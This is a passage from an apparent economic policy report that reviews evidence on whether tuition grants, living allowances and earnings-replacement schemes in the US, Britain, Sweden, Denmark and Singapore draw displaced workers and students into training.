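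Perez-Johnson and colleagues also asked people who did not train for their reasons. Between 33% and 40% had found a job or needed to look for one, and 16% to 22% gave financial reasons. Since just over a quarter of people did not train, financial reasons kept about five in every 100 people from training, and jobs or job-hunting kept about ten. Even with the large voucher, which on average covered the whole fee, 16% of those who did not train gave financial reasons, and some of them presumably meant rent and food.

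### Pell grants for short courses

The Pell trials come closer to comparing a subsidised course with an unsubsidised one. Pell grants normally go to people without a bachelor's degree, for courses of at least 15 weeks. Between 2012 and 2017 the US Department of Education let 46 colleges waive these rules for some students. Thomas, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) evaluated the results in *The Effects of Expanding Pell Grant Eligibility for Short Occupational Training Programs*.

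One trial offered low-income graduates grants for job courses lasting up to a year, such as nursing. The other covered courses that averaged about 11 weeks, and truck driving was the most common course among those who finished. A lottery gave applicants a 60% chance of receiving an offer.

| | Graduates, courses of up to a year | Very short courses |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 414 | 2,270 |
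| Enrolled, with a grant offer | 78% | 66% |
| Enrolled, without one | 52% | 52% |
| Completed a course, with a grant offer | 52% | 47% |
| Completed a course, without one | 36% | 38% |
| Used the grant, among those offered it | 67% | 52% |
| Average grant, among those who used it | $3,577 | $1,312 |

Few of those who missed out on the offer went to another college instead. When Thomas and colleagues counted enrolment anywhere, the offer still raised it by 20 percentage points among graduates and 14 percentage points in the other trial.

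In the graduate trial, the offer raised enrolment by 46 percentage points among displaced workers, compared with about 14 points among other graduates. Judging from the averages, only about 155 of the 414 graduates were displaced, so the 46-point estimate could easily be 15 points too high or too low. Graduates were also classed as displaced based on the student aid form, where anyone drawing unemployment benefits could tick the box. In the trial of very short courses, the offer worked about equally well for people in different employment situations.

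A small grant had a surprisingly large effect. Spread over 20 years at 4% interest, a saving of $1,312 lowers the raise a student needs to break even by less than $100 a year. It is hard to believe that 15 of every 100 applicants were within $100 a year of breaking even. More likely, many of them could not pay the fee at the start of the course or were reluctant to risk the money. This shortage of cash makes tuition a bigger obstacle than its share of the total cost would suggest.

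Most of the money nevertheless went to people who would have studied anyway. Of every 100 people offered a grant for a very short course, 52 used it and about 15 enrolled because of it. If the grant accounts for all the extra enrolment, about 37 of the 52 would have enrolled without it. The same calculation for the graduate trial gives 41 of 67. The grants therefore cost about $4,500 per additional student in the trial of very short courses and $9,200 in the graduate trial.

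The additional students probably did not make large gains, but they may have made modest ones. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, the offers did not raise employment or earnings in the medium to long term. But the offers added only 9 to 17 course completions per 100 people. If each extra completion raised pay by 7%, average pay for the whole group would rise by about 1%, too little for trials of this size to detect.

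### Workforce Pell

Congress has since opened Pell grants to short courses nationwide. The Congressional Research Service's *Workforce Pell Grants* (2026) describes the rules, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The grants cover approved courses that last at least eight weeks but less than 15, and people with a bachelor's degree can apply.

The size of a Pell grant depends on the length of the course. The largest grant for a full year is $7,395, and a student on an 11-week course might get up to $3,081. A student on an eight-week course can get at most $1,260, according to figures from the think tank New America in ABC News' *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training* (2026).

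To keep out ineffective courses, the law requires that at least 70% of students finish and at least 70% of finishers find work. Fees also can't be higher than the amount by which graduates' median pay exceeds 150% of the poverty line, a threshold of $23,940 for a single person in 2026.

Workforce Pell leaves most living costs to students, who can't take out federal loans for the same course. In the graduate trial, a third of the people offered a grant also borrowed, $12,950 on average, and they could spend that money on rent and food. Technical Education Post's *Workforce Pell Becomes Real* (2026) lists transport, child care, licensing exams and lost work time as other costs that may remain.

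Sydney Webb, a 26-year-old bartender in North Carolina, took an eight-week nursing assistant course before her college had approval for the new Workforce Pell grants. The registration fee was $255, but she also halved her working hours. If she normally earned $300 a week, an invented figure, she would have lost $1,200 in pay, nearly five times the fee. Under the usual Pell rules, a student with the full $1,260 grant could put what was left after the fee towards lost pay, so for very cheap courses Workforce Pell also replaces a little income.

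Displaced workers may not qualify for Pell grants immediately. Thomas and colleagues put the usual limit at a family income of about $50,000 when they wrote, and the worker in the invented example earned $52,500 before the layoff.

The scheme has started slowly. By the end of June, only 12 states had set up a way for colleges to apply, according to NPR's *Federal money for workforce training begins, but few programs qualify* (2026). The first approved course, for ambulance technicians in Iowa, could offer grants from 4 August. A medical assistant course in Indiana followed, and dozens more were waiting at the end of August. With so few courses open, early enrolment would be a poor measure of demand.

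### From applicants to all displaced workers

The Education Department expects about 190,000 people a year to receive Workforce Pell grants. If the share of new students is the same as in the trial of very short courses, about 55,000 of them would not have studied otherwise. Even if all 55,000 were displaced workers, the grants would draw in only about 2% of the roughly 2.5 million workers displaced each year.

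Free tuition on a larger scale might do better, but the trial results can't be applied directly to all displaced workers, because colleges offered the grants only to people who had already applied for aid. Suppose ten out of every 100 displaced workers choose a course and apply for aid, which is close to the share of Ohio's long-tenured displaced workers who eventually enrolled. A grant that raised enrolment among those ten by 15 to 46 percentage points would bring in 1.5 to 4.6 more workers per 100. Publicity could persuade others to apply, and the trials would have missed them.

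## What did past education expansions show about paying people to study?

Tuition grants don't cover rent and food. Several large expansions before 2008 also gave students a living allowance, or took place while the wages they gave up were changing. Payments seem to have raised enrolment, but often by only a few percentage points, and younger people responded more than older ones.

| Expansion | Fees | Money to live on | Who could get it |
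|---|---|---|---|
| US high school movement, 1910–1940 | Free schools | None | Teenagers |
| GI Bill, from 1944 | Up to $500 a year | $65 a month, or $90 if married | US veterans of the Second World War |
| Manpower Development and Training Act, from 1962 | Free courses | Up to about the average unemployment benefit | Mostly unemployed heads of household |
| Knowledge Lift, 1997–2002 | Free courses | Equal to unemployment benefit | Unemployed adults in Sweden |
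| Education Maintenance Allowance, from 1999 | Free schools and colleges | Up to £30 a week | Teenagers from poorer families in Britain |

### High schools and factory jobs

American public high schools were free, and nobody paid teenagers to attend. The wage a teenager could earn by working instead differed from town to town. Between 1910 and 1940, the share of young people enrolled in secondary school rose from 18% to 71% (Goldin and Katz 2003, *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State*).

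Goldin (1994), in *How America Graduated from High School*, found that schooling was particularly low where industries that hired young people dominated. A 14-year-old in a mill town could earn a wage, so an extra year of school cost the family more than in a town without a mill. Enrolment rose further during the Depression, when such jobs were scarce. Families also had less money then, which should have pushed teenagers out of school, but the loss of job prospects seems to have mattered more, as it did for the young adults in the housing-boom study.

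Goldin also found low schooling where many immigrants had settled, and these places may often have been the same mill towns. Factories that hired people without diplomas also gave teenagers less reason to earn one. But young people in states with rich farmland and little manufacturing stayed in school even though many later had to move away to use what they had learned, which weakens that explanation.

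Goldin and Katz estimate that compulsory schooling and child labour laws explain at most 5% of the rise in enrolment between 1910 and 1939. A ban on child labour takes away the wage a pupil could earn, so its small effect counts against the idea that forgone pay was the main barrier. But the effect may also have been small because employers ignored the laws, or because states passed them after most of the affected children were already in school.

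This is reasonable evidence that forgone pay can keep people out of education. It is a poor guide to how strongly adults respond, because teenagers gave up a beginner's wage, usually lived with their parents and had more than 40 years to earn the money back.

### Paying teenagers to stay on

Britain's Education Maintenance Allowance is the cleanest test of the five, because it gave students an income while fees stayed at zero. It began in 1999 as a pilot in 15 of England's 150 local authorities, spread to 41 more in 2000 and reached the rest of the country in 2004. Students aged 16 to 19 from poorer families received up to £30 a week in term time if they stayed in full-time education and attended their lessons. With bonuses, they could get £1,400 a year, nearly a quarter of what a 16- or 17-year-old would have earned working full-time at the minimum wage.

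In *Conditional Cash Transfers and School Dropout Rates* (2009), Dearden, Emmerson and colleagues compared teenagers in pilot areas with teenagers in similar areas that did not yet have the allowance. They estimated that the allowance raised full-time participation by about 4.5 percentage points in the first year, and the share who stayed for two years by about 6.7 points. They also found some evidence that a shortage of cash explained part of the effect.

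The national expansion had a smaller effect. *Paying Disadvantaged Teenagers to Stay in School* (Britton, Ridpath and colleagues, 2026) studied about 109,000 students who received free school meals, nearly all of them poor enough to qualify for the full £30. Some lived in areas where the allowance began in 2004, and others in similar areas that already had it. The researchers measured the change in enrolment in the newly covered areas between the school years just before and just after 2004, then subtracted the change in the other areas over the same years.

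The allowance raised full-time education at age 16 to 17 by 2.9 percentage points, from 51%. A year later the gain was 1.6 points, from 38%. Britton and colleagues offer several reasons why the estimated effect was larger in the pilot. The £30 had lost some of its value to inflation by 2004. The pilot researchers compared different areas at one point in time, and those areas may have differed for other reasons. They also relied on surveys, in which recipients may have been less likely than other students to describe a light timetable as part-time.

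The later estimate is more reliable because it uses official records and accounts for lasting differences between areas. Even if the pilot's larger estimate were correct, most of the teenagers who were not in education would have stayed out of it.

Most of the money went to students who would have stayed in education anyway. Of every 100 poor teenagers, about 54 were in full-time education after the allowance was introduced, about three of them because of it. Estimated take-up among those eligible for £30 was 89%. If the same share of the 54 claimed, a year of payments at £1,200 each cost roughly £57,000, or about £20,000 for each extra student. The Pell trials cost $4,500 to $9,200 per extra student, but their applicants had already chosen a course. The money paid to the other students was not simply wasted, because it went to poor households.

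Students who would have stayed in education anyway used some of the money to work less. Full-time students with good exam results at 16 earned about £290 a year less from part-time jobs, a fall of about a sixth. Their exam scores at 18 improved slightly and more of them entered university, but the number who graduated did not clearly rise.

Students with the weakest results were more likely to stay on for the first year, but not for the second. By age 17 to 18 they were 3.4 percentage points more likely to be out of education, training and work. Britton and colleagues suspect that many dropped out partway through the year, when it was harder to find a job or a training place. The group as a whole committed fewer crimes, but earned less in their twenties.

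Overall, the allowance did not raise earnings by age 31, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 0.3% a year among people in work. McKendrick (2022) reports more favourable effects in *Paying Students to Stay in School*, but he assumes that measured characteristics account for every relevant difference between recipients and other students.

Many of the teenagers who stayed out of education had little pay to lose. Before the allowance began, 35% of the poor students were in neither education nor training at 17 to 18. Judging from tax records, those with no job or very low earnings outnumbered those with a steady wage by more than four to one. Something other than a good job must have kept most of this group out.

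The payment was small, and a larger one might have done more. Of every 100 people aged 16 to 17, 49 were not in full-time education. If four times the money had four times the effect, it would have brought in about 11 of those 49. Nobody tested a payment that large, so this is a rough guess.

### Veterans at college

The GI Bill helped veterans with both tuition and lost income. The government paid colleges up to $500 a year for each veteran's tuition and books, which was enough for Harvard, and paid the veteran a monthly allowance. Bound and Turner (1999), in *Going to War and Going to College*, estimated that the allowance replaced about half of the pay a single veteran gave up and about 70% for a married one. They based this on the median income of the whole population. Men in their early twenties would probably have earned less than that, so the allowance may have replaced a larger share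 of their lost pay.

Under the GI Bill, anyone who had served more than 90 days in World War II could claim at least a year of support for study, and most could claim four. About 2.2 million veterans, one in eight, used it to go to college. Many would have gone anyway, because the war had only delayed them.

Bound and Turner used dates of birth to estimate how many more men went to college because of the Second World War and the GI Bill. More than three-quarters of white men born between 1920 and the middle of 1926 served in the war. Men who turned 18 after Japan surrendered in August 1945 were much less likely to have served. If service and the benefits raised college attendance, the older men should have had more college education than expected from the long-term trend.

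Men old enough to have served in World War II completed about 0.15 more years of college on average than younger men, and the share who finished college was about 4 percentage points higher. But some of the younger men served in the Korean War and earned education benefits of their own, which narrowed the gap. After accounting for this, Bound and Turner estimate that World War II service and G.I. Bill benefits together added 0.23 to 0.36 years of college and raised the share who finished by 5 to 8 percentage points. They called the effect moderate in 1999 and "substantial" in the published article.

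Simply comparing veterans with other men gives a larger gain, 0.4 to 0.5 years, but this is misleading because the armed forces had turned away men who were ill or could not read. The birth-date method deals with that problem, but it cannot separate the effects of the allowance, the tuition payment and military service itself.

The Korean War version of the bill offers a rough way to separate tuition from living costs. Congress replaced the $500 tuition payment with a higher monthly allowance of $110 to $160, depending on the number of dependants, and veterans paid their own fees from it. Over a nine-month year, a single Second World War veteran on $65 a month could receive up to $1,085, of which $585 was cash. A single Korean War veteran received $990, all in cash. After paying $200 in fees, the Korean War veteran had $790 left to live on, compared with $585 for the earlier veteran, though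 prices had risen in the meantime.

If living costs were the main barrier, one might expect the extra cash to bring in more students. Between 47% and 57% of Korean War veterans born from 1932 to 1935 used their benefits, compared with about 50% of Second World War veterans born from 1923 to 1928. These similar rates fit Becker's rule, which treats the two kinds of help alike, but they are weak evidence. Men could postpone service during the Korean War by going to college, so those who served were a different mix of people than in the Second World War.

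Use of the GI Bill also varied with age. Only 27% to 40% of veterans born about five years before the 1923 to 1928 group used the benefits. Bound and Turner suggest that these men were less likely to have had their education interrupted, more likely to have a job to go back to, and perhaps less keen on school because of their age. All three reasons apply even more strongly to a displaced worker in their forties. Only about a quarter of eligible workers took courses through TAA, which offered a similar package.

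Money was not enough where colleges offered too few opportunities. The estimates above are for white men. The effects may have differed for Black veterans, partly because they did not have the same opportunities at colleges (Turner and Bound, 2002, *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide*).

### Training allowances in the 1960s

Trainees under the *Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962* were more like today's displaced workers, because the law was for unemployed people who needed a new skill. It provided training allowances for up to 52 weeks. The allowance could not exceed the state's average unemployment benefit, unless the trainee's own benefit would have been higher. Unemployed heads of household with at least three years' work experience could receive it, and some people in their early twenties could receive smaller amounts.

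People already drawing an average unemployment benefit got no extra money at first by enrolling. The allowance mattered mostly to people whose benefits had run out or were unusually low.

By 1972 the terms were better. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Training Allowances and Readjustment Programs*, trainees needed only one year's work experience and could receive the allowance for up to 104 weeks. They got $5 a week for each dependant, up to $30, and could work 20 hours a week without losing any of the allowance. Trainees without dependants got an extra $10 a week after the tenth week, which gave them a reason to stay. The total still could not exceed 80% of the average wage in jobs covered by the state's unemployment insurance.

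The 1.9 million people who trained under the Act received free courses, and many also received an allowance, so the total doesn't show what the allowance added. One could compare heads of household with other unemployed people, who could take a free course but generally got no allowance. But the two groups differed in many other ways, including how badly they needed a wage.

The best evidence on money comes from interviews. *A Nationwide Evaluation of M.D.T.A. Institutional Job Training Programs* (Main, 1966) uses interviews with 1,197 trainees, most of whom had started courses in 1964. It also uses interviews with 925 people who had been unemployed at about the same time, mostly friends, relatives or neighbours of the trainees, and with 136 people whom officials had referred to courses they never started.

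Half of the 925 had not heard of the programme, and 78% of those said they would have been interested. Among those who had known about it and wanted to train but had not, the most common reasons were that officials had said they were ineligible or refused to accept them (16%), the class was full (15%) or they had applied and heard nothing back (13%). Only 9% had found a job. A lack of information and places seems to have kept these people from training more than a lack of money did.

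Money mattered more once people had been offered a place. Of the 136 who did not take up their referral, 28% gave at least one financial reason, and 10% said the allowance was too small. Among the 413 trainees who dropped out, 25% had taken a job because they needed the money, 12% mentioned a low allowance or other money problems, and 10% had taken a job without mentioning money. In total, 43% gave at least one of these reasons. Women more often left because of illness or family problems.

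About a third of the trainees in the sample dropped out, and roughly 15 in every 100 trainees left early for a job or because of money. That is a sizeable loss for a programme that offered free courses and allowances, though most trainees finished or left for other reasons. Jobs were becoming easier to find, so some of those who left may have benefited.

The respondents differed from typical displaced workers. Half of the non-trainees and most of the trainees were under 30, and many were poor even by the standards of the time. More than half of the families that reported an income had less than $60 a week before the training began. Such people had little pay to give up and probably few savings. The interviews may therefore overstate the cash problem and understate how strongly a good wage attracts someone who has spent 15 years in a steady job.

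The early evaluations also don't settle whether the courses were worth the lost pay. *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 1995) explains that some of them only compared trainees' earnings before and after the course. People tend to enter training at a low point, often just after losing a job, and many would have seen their earnings recover without it.

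### Sweden's Knowledge Lift

The adults in Sweden's Knowledge Lift are the closest match to displaced workers, but the effect of paying them to study is also the hardest to determine. From 1997 to 2002, the programme aimed to raise low-skilled workers to a medium skill level, on a scale Sweden had not tried before. Unemployed adults could study while receiving support equal to their unemployment benefit.

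Someone already on benefits therefore lost no current income by enrolling, but still gave up the job they might have found. For the worker in the invented example, the benefit would replace about 54% of the pay from the next job. If the benefit would have lasted all year for someone who kept looking for work, a free year-long course would cost the worker about $11,700 in lost income, compared with $25,200 without any support. A raise of about $860 a year for 20 years would repay that loss.

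That is a much lower hurdle than most displaced Americans face, and it would probably bring in many people with poor job prospects. It does less for a worker with a job offer, who would have been employed all year and so would still lose about $19,400 by studying.

Sweden funded more adult education places as well as financial support for students, so high enrolment alone cannot show how many people came for the money. The main studies focus on the programme's effects rather than on why people enrolled. *The knowledge lift* (Albrecht, van den Berg and Vroman, 2004) estimated how taking part affected people's employment and income, allowing for lasting differences between individuals and for some to gain more than others. *The aggregate labor market effects of the Swedish knowledge lift program* (2008), by the same economists, used a labour market model built from data that predate the programme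 to predict the effects of having more skilled workers. The predicted overall effects were positive.

If the Knowledge Lift had a positive effect on the labour market, it would be a better use of public money than the British allowance seems to have been. But that effect would not show that lost income was the main barrier to study. Testing that would require comparing similar adults who had access to the same free courses but received different amounts of support.

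## Do schemes that replace earnings during study draw workers in?

Differences between US states after 2008 allow something close to that comparison. People who had lost a job could draw unemployment insurance (UI) for far longer in some states than in others. Among young people who had lost a job, ten extra weeks of benefits raised college enrolment by about one percentage point.

Denmark, Sweden and Singapore have since gone further by paying adults specifically to study. In Denmark, several times as many unemployed people started courses after the government raised the payment and relaxed the rules in 2020. Sweden offers 80% of the old wage, but only a third of the first year's students said they would probably not have studied without it. Nearly all of them already had jobs.

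### Longer unemployment benefits in the United States

During the recession, the maximum length of unemployment benefits ranged from the usual 26 weeks to 99 weeks. It depended on when Congress extended benefits, whether the state's unemployment rate had passed a set level, and whether the state had joined an optional extension. Barr and Turner (2014) used these differences as a natural experiment in *Out of Work and Into School*.

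One study used a yearly government household survey to examine people aged 20 to 30 who were unemployed because they had lost a job. It related each person's chance of being in college to the number of weeks of unemployment insurance available when that person became unemployed, controlling for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes, and each state's unemployment rate.

Ten more weeks of benefits raised the chance of being enrolled by just over 1 percentage point, a relative increase of just under 15%. The effect was a little over 2 points when measured using the number of weeks on offer in August, just before the college year. At the lower estimate, going from 26 weeks to 99 would have roughly doubled enrolment in this group if every extra week had the same effect.

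Longer benefits made no difference to unemployed people who had quit or were looking for a first job, few of whom can claim unemployment insurance (UI). That makes it less likely that some other feature of hard-hit states caused the rise. The survey does not record who received UI, which probably makes the estimate too low.

State rules on study also seem to matter, because claimants can keep their benefits while studying only if the state approves the course. Delaware and California approved almost any undergraduate programme, while Alabama and South Carolina approved mainly vocational ones. The effect of longer benefits looked larger in states that approved academic courses, though Barr and Turner (2015) call this evidence suggestive.

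They also estimate that the extensions explain nearly 40% of the link between unemployment and enrolment among people in their twenties. Some of the students in the studies of slumps who seemed to enrol because jobs were scarce may therefore have enrolled because their benefits lasted longer.

The study can't show whether the extra weeks of benefits had their effect by giving people cash or by lowering the price of study, because longer benefits do both. It also provides little evidence about 45-year-olds, because the job losers who enrolled were 23 on average.

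TAA officials reported the opposite response to the same extensions, with workers putting off their courses, but TAA already offered its trainees an income.

Longer UI is a very expensive policy if the only aim is to raise enrolment. At the current average of $492 a week, ten more weeks cost up to $4,920 per claimant. If 100 claimants used them all, about one more would enrol, at a cost of roughly $400,000. That is at least 40 times the cost per extra student in the Pell trials. The comparison is harsh on UI, because many claimants find work before using the extra weeks and the main purpose of UI is to support people while they look.

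### What three countries pay

Sweden opened its transition study support in October 2022, as part of a package that also gave employers more freedom over whom to lay off. The state pays 80% of previous earnings up to SEK 21,300 a month, more than five times the grant in ordinary student aid (Fredriksson and Seim 2024, *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet?*). Many private-sector employees also get a top-up under collective agreements, bringing the total to 80% of monthly pay up to about SEK 32,500 and 65% up to about SEK 66,500.

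Denmark's scheme is only for the unemployed. Jørgensen and Fabricius (2024), in *Educational boost with 110% of the unemployment benefit rate*, describe a right to train for a shortage occupation while receiving slightly more than the usual benefit. Singapore's allowance is for mid-career citizens and replaces half of their average income, according to Temasek Polytechnic's *Investing in Yourself*.

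| | Sweden | Denmark | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 80% of old pay | 110% of the person's own unemployment benefit | 50% of average income |
| Monthly cap | SEK 21,300, plus any top-up | Follows the cap on unemployment benefit | S$3,000 |
| Who qualifies | Ages 27 to 62, with 8 years' work in the last 14 and 12 months in the last 24 | Unemployed, aged 30 or over, unskilled or with outdated skills | Citizens aged 40 or over |
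| Study covered | Up to a year full-time for under-40s; no limit on course length above that age | A full vocational qualification, even if benefits would run out first | Approved full-time courses |
| People supported | 5,200 in 2023 and 12,400 in 2024 | Over 2,700 from August 2020 to August 2022 | 5,300 in 2025 |
| Spending | SEK 577 million in 2023 and 1.2 billion in 2024 | DKK 200 million in 2023 | Over S$30 million committed by July 2025 |

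For the hypothetical worker who used to earn $52,500, a year of study costs $25,200 in pay. It also costs about $9,000 in unemployment benefits the worker would have received while looking for a job, if the new payment replaces them. Leaving caps aside, Sweden's 80% of former pay would be $42,000, so the worker would be about $7,800 better off studying, whether or not the course was any good. The worker would be about $8,000 worse off on Singapore's terms and about $9,400 worse off on Denmark's.

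The caps matter most for better-paid workers. Someone earning SEK 40,000 a month in Sweden would get 53% of that from the state. With the top-up, the share rises to about 77%, if the 65% rate applies only to pay above the lower limit.

### Did more people start courses?

Denmark has paid three different rates for the same kind of course, which makes its records useful. From 2015, job centres could refer unemployed people over 30 to vocational training. Trainees got 80% of the maximum unemployment benefit, so many had to accept a cut in income or borrow the difference. From 2017, trainees in shortage occupations kept their full benefit, and from August 2020 they received 110% of it. The labour market agency's count of referrals is in Styrelsen for Arbejdsmarked og Rekruttering's *Kvantitativ analyse af uddannelsesløft* (2021):

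| Year | 80% of maximum benefit | 100% of own benefit | 110% of own benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 253 | – | – | 253 |
| 2017 | 299 | 163 | – | 462 |
| 2018 | 259 | 238 | – | 497 |
| 2019 | 264 | 256 | – | 520 |
| 2020 | 243 | 276 | 387 | 906 |

Each new rate brought in more people, and the numbers on the older rates barely fell. This suggests that most of the newcomers would not have trained on the lower rate.

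The rise in 2020 looks too large to come from the money alone. Referrals rose from about 23 a month at the 100% rate to nearly 80 at the 110% rate, but the higher rate adds only $43 a week to the invented worker's $434 benefit.

Several other things changed at the same time. The 2020 reform let people finish a course after their benefits would have run out. A 2018 evaluation had listed the lack of that option, along with poor information, as a particular problem. The pandemic had raised unemployment. Job centres also began to promote the courses. In a survey reported in Styrelsen for Arbejdsmarked og Rekruttering's *Evaluering af den midlertidige ret til uddannelsesløft og korte kurser* (2021), about 80% of the job centres that responded said they had put more effort into advising people about them.

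The same evaluation reports interviews with 38 people who had chosen to train at the 110% rate. Nine in ten said the rate had been decisive. Yet 64% named good job prospects as a main reason for choosing a course, and staff in a few municipalities thought people would have enrolled for 100%. The trainees stressed that they did not want their income to fall. The interviews are weak support for the 110% rate in particular, because there were only 38 and none were with people who had turned the offer down. They fit better with the idea that people avoid training when it means a cut in income.

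The increase lasted beyond the first months. Jørgensen and Fabricius report 3,920 people in upskilling schemes of this kind between August 2020 and August 2022, or about 157 a month, compared with 1,276 between January 2018 and July 2020, or about 41 a month. The numbers are still small for a country of six million people. Beskæftigelsesministeriet (2022), the employment ministry, lowered its count of starts at the 110% rate up to October 2021 from 2,200 to about 1,900.

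Denmark made the 110% rate permanent at the start of 2024. It abolished the 80% scheme on 1 February 2026 to simplify the system (Københavns Kommune, 2026), but kept the higher rate. The 2026 list of eligible courses includes training for electricians, care workers, lorry drivers and office administrators (Styrelsen for Arbejdsmarked og Rekruttering, *Positivliste for uddannelsesløft med 110 pct. dagpenge 2026*, 2025).

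Few Danes seem to have turned down or left a course to take a job. Between 2015 and 2020, job centres referred 274 people to a course that they never started, and about 80% of them were still unemployed a month after the planned start. Of the 428 who dropped out, 71% were unemployed in the month after they stopped and only 14% had a job. With a benefit covering their living costs, most of these people didn't start or finish for reasons other than lost pay.

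Singapore's figures are harder to interpret, because the government cut the price of courses before it introduced an allowance for lost income. In May 2024 it gave citizens aged 40 and over a S$4,000 credit for course fees. The number of people taking courses aimed at better jobs rose from 95,000 in 2023 to 112,000 in 2024, according to SkillsFuture Singapore's *SkillsFuture Year-In-Review 2024* (2025). The allowance followed in spring 2025, and 123,000 people took such courses that year, according to SkillsFuture Singapore's *More than 1 in 2 eligible Singaporeans aged 30-75 utilised SkillsFuture Credit*.

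Enrolment therefore grew faster after the fee credit than after the allowance, but the comparison is unfair. The credit covers many kinds of course, while the allowance covered only long full-time ones in 2025, when both were available.

The Singapore Ministry of Education (2025) counted more than 3,200 successful applications for the allowance in its first three months, worth a little over S$9,000 each on average. But the number of people taking career-transition courses grew from about 1,500 to about 8,500 in the year to April 2025, and almost all of that growth came before the allowance could have had any effect.

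Since March 2026, Singapore has also paid part-time learners a flat S$300 a month. The Star's *New workforce initiatives must offer targeted support for all* (2025) reported the plan when the government announced it. SkillsFuture Singapore describes the payment as help with incidental expenses, not lost income.

### How many Swedes would have studied anyway?

Deadweight is the main charge against the Swedish scheme, and the two estimates of it are far apart.

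In *Erfarenheter av omställningsstudiestöd* (2025), a report by the student aid agency CSN, 33% of those who received the support in 2023 said they would not, or probably would not, have started studying without it. Most of the others, half of all recipients, would have applied for ordinary student aid instead. Supporting that half cost SEK 206 million more than ordinary aid would have, out of total payments of SEK 577 million. Total payments come to about SEK 336,000 for each student who needed the support to enrol, three times what the average student received.

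Fredriksson and Seim found no sign in official records that the support drew anyone into study. They compared applicants the agency approved with those it refused, and tracked the share of each group with any pay from work each month. The two groups had similar incomes before they applied. When courses began, the share with pay from work fell by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that refused applicants studied too.

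That result deserves some weight because it is based on what people did, not on what they later told a survey. But there are reasons to think it understates the scheme's effect. The agency often decided so late that people had to start a course before they knew whether they would get the money. Anyone who couldn't risk that would have stayed at work whether or not they were approved. The comparison also covers only people who applied. A worker who first thought about college because of the new support, applied, was turned down and went anyway would count as unaffected by the scheme.

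Whether someone has any pay from work is also a crude measure of studying. Refused applicants may have kept more hours at work or chosen shorter courses, and the figures would not show it.

In the first round, in October 2022, people who had already started a course could apply, so some of the support was bound to go to people who would have studied anyway. From April 2023 they could no longer apply, but Fredriksson and Seim found the same pattern in that round.

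The survey figure is probably the better guide to the whole scheme, though grant recipients may be inclined to say that the grant mattered. If the figure is accurate, about two-thirds of the students would have enrolled without it, which is close to the share in the Pell trials.

### Did the queues mean high demand?

By the end of 2024, 68,900 people had applied for the Swedish support, which seems to show strong demand, but only 23% of the 61,700 who had received a decision were successful. In the first round, the agency turned down many people because their course was too long or too short or they had not worked enough.

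Slow administration explains much of the queue. CSN explained in an earlier report that the government started the reform so soon after announcing it that staff had no computer system for the applications and handled every one by hand. Hjortsberg (2025), in *Omställningsstudiestödet*, blames the delays on short preparation, missing software, complicated rules and the many ineligible applications. The social insurance agency also has to work out each successful applicant's yearly income before the student aid agency can set the payment. The two agencies were still trying to speed this up in 2026, according to Försäkringskassan's *Uppdrag att effektivisera processen om fastställande av årlig inkomst gällande omställningsstudiestöd*.

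The budget figures support the same conclusion. Parliament set aside SEK 1.36 billion for 2023, and the government's accounts show that it spent SEK 625 million, less than half. Fredriksson and Seim attribute the gap mainly to slow handling. Yet in the April 2023 round the agency refused many people, saying the money had run out. The sources don't explain this discrepancy, but the agency may have set aside money for awards that it paid late or never paid, since some applicants did not register for their course.

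So demand was higher than the scheme met, but the 68,900 applications are a poor measure of it. Some came from people who could never have qualified, and some people who did qualify probably gave up waiting. Handling times had improved by the end of 2025, according to CSN's *Årsredovisning 2025*. Later application rounds should therefore be a better test of whether an income brings people into study, because applicants can find out before term starts whether they will get the income.

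### Who received the money?

A displaced worker could qualify for Sweden's scheme, because it requires only 12 months of work in the last 24. But CSN found that the great majority of students had a job when they began. A few may have been about to lose it, since slightly more students were unemployed after their studies than before.

Fredriksson and Seim found that about 0.4% of workers aged 30 to 55 with steady earnings applied in the first two rounds. Applicants had 13.3 years of education on average, and each extra year of schooling raised the chance of applying by a tenth. Of those who applied, 29% were approved, and each extra year of schooling also raised the chance of approval, by 2.6 percentage points.

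Workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to a measure built from patents, were 0.7 percentage points less likely to apply than workers in the least exposed, a large gap given an average application rate of 0.4%. AI exposure does not predict job loss, so staying in their occupations may not have been a mistake. Exposure to automation more broadly had no clear relationship with applications.

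People whose age, pay, industry and time in the job put them at higher risk of unemployment were more likely to apply but less likely to be approved. For someone whose risk was 5 percentage points higher, the chance of approval was 12 points lower. This may be partly because the agency turned down people with weaker work histories, as it must under the work requirement. That rule is meant to reserve support for established workers, but it also tends to exclude those closest to losing their jobs.

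Sweden's scheme reached middle-aged people, who in other countries rarely take up study when it becomes cheaper. Of those approved by June 2024, about 1,660 were under 40 and at least 4,465 were 40 or older, according to CSN's *Statistik över personer som har fått bifall på ansökan om omställningsstudiestöd* (2024). The rules favoured older applicants, since under-40s could get support for no more than a year, but thousands of people in their forties and fifties still chose to study when most of their pay continued.

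Only unemployed people can use the Danish scheme. Of those referred between 2015 and 2020, about a third were 35 to 44 and another third were 45 to 54. Nearly half had worked for less than 40% of the previous year, and only 11% had been in nearly full-time work. Many therefore had little pay to give up, and the benefit covered most of what they would lose by studying. That may be why a modest payment was enough to draw them in. Someone laid off after 15 years in a steady job, with a fair chance of finding another, would lose much more by enrolling.

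### Did the students earn more afterwards?

Replacing people's earnings while they study seems to help them pass their courses. Swedish university students on the new support passed 90.1% of the credits they had signed up for, compared with 86.5% for similar students on ordinary aid. CSN suggests they did better because they worked less while studying, though they may also have been more motivated.

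There is little sign yet of higher pay. Those who had finished their studies were earning 6.3% less in real terms than before, a slightly smaller fall than for Swedish employees in general. The follow-up was too short and the group too small to show an effect in either direction. Just over half of those who had definitely finished had moved to a different industry, so the support may have helped some people change careers.

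In Denmark, 24% of those who completed a qualification under the scheme were employed a month later and 55% after a year. Nobody has compared them with similar people who did not train. Most of those who qualified had studied under the older rates, and some were looking for work during the pandemic.

Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Effekten af ordinær uddannelse for lediges arbejdsmarkedstilknytning* compares unemployed people in Denmark who began an ordinary qualification with similar people who did not. For those on unemployment benefit with no previous qualification, it took 12 years for total pay, counting the years of study, to overtake the comparison group's. For people who already had a qualification, the ministry found no gain in employment or pay.

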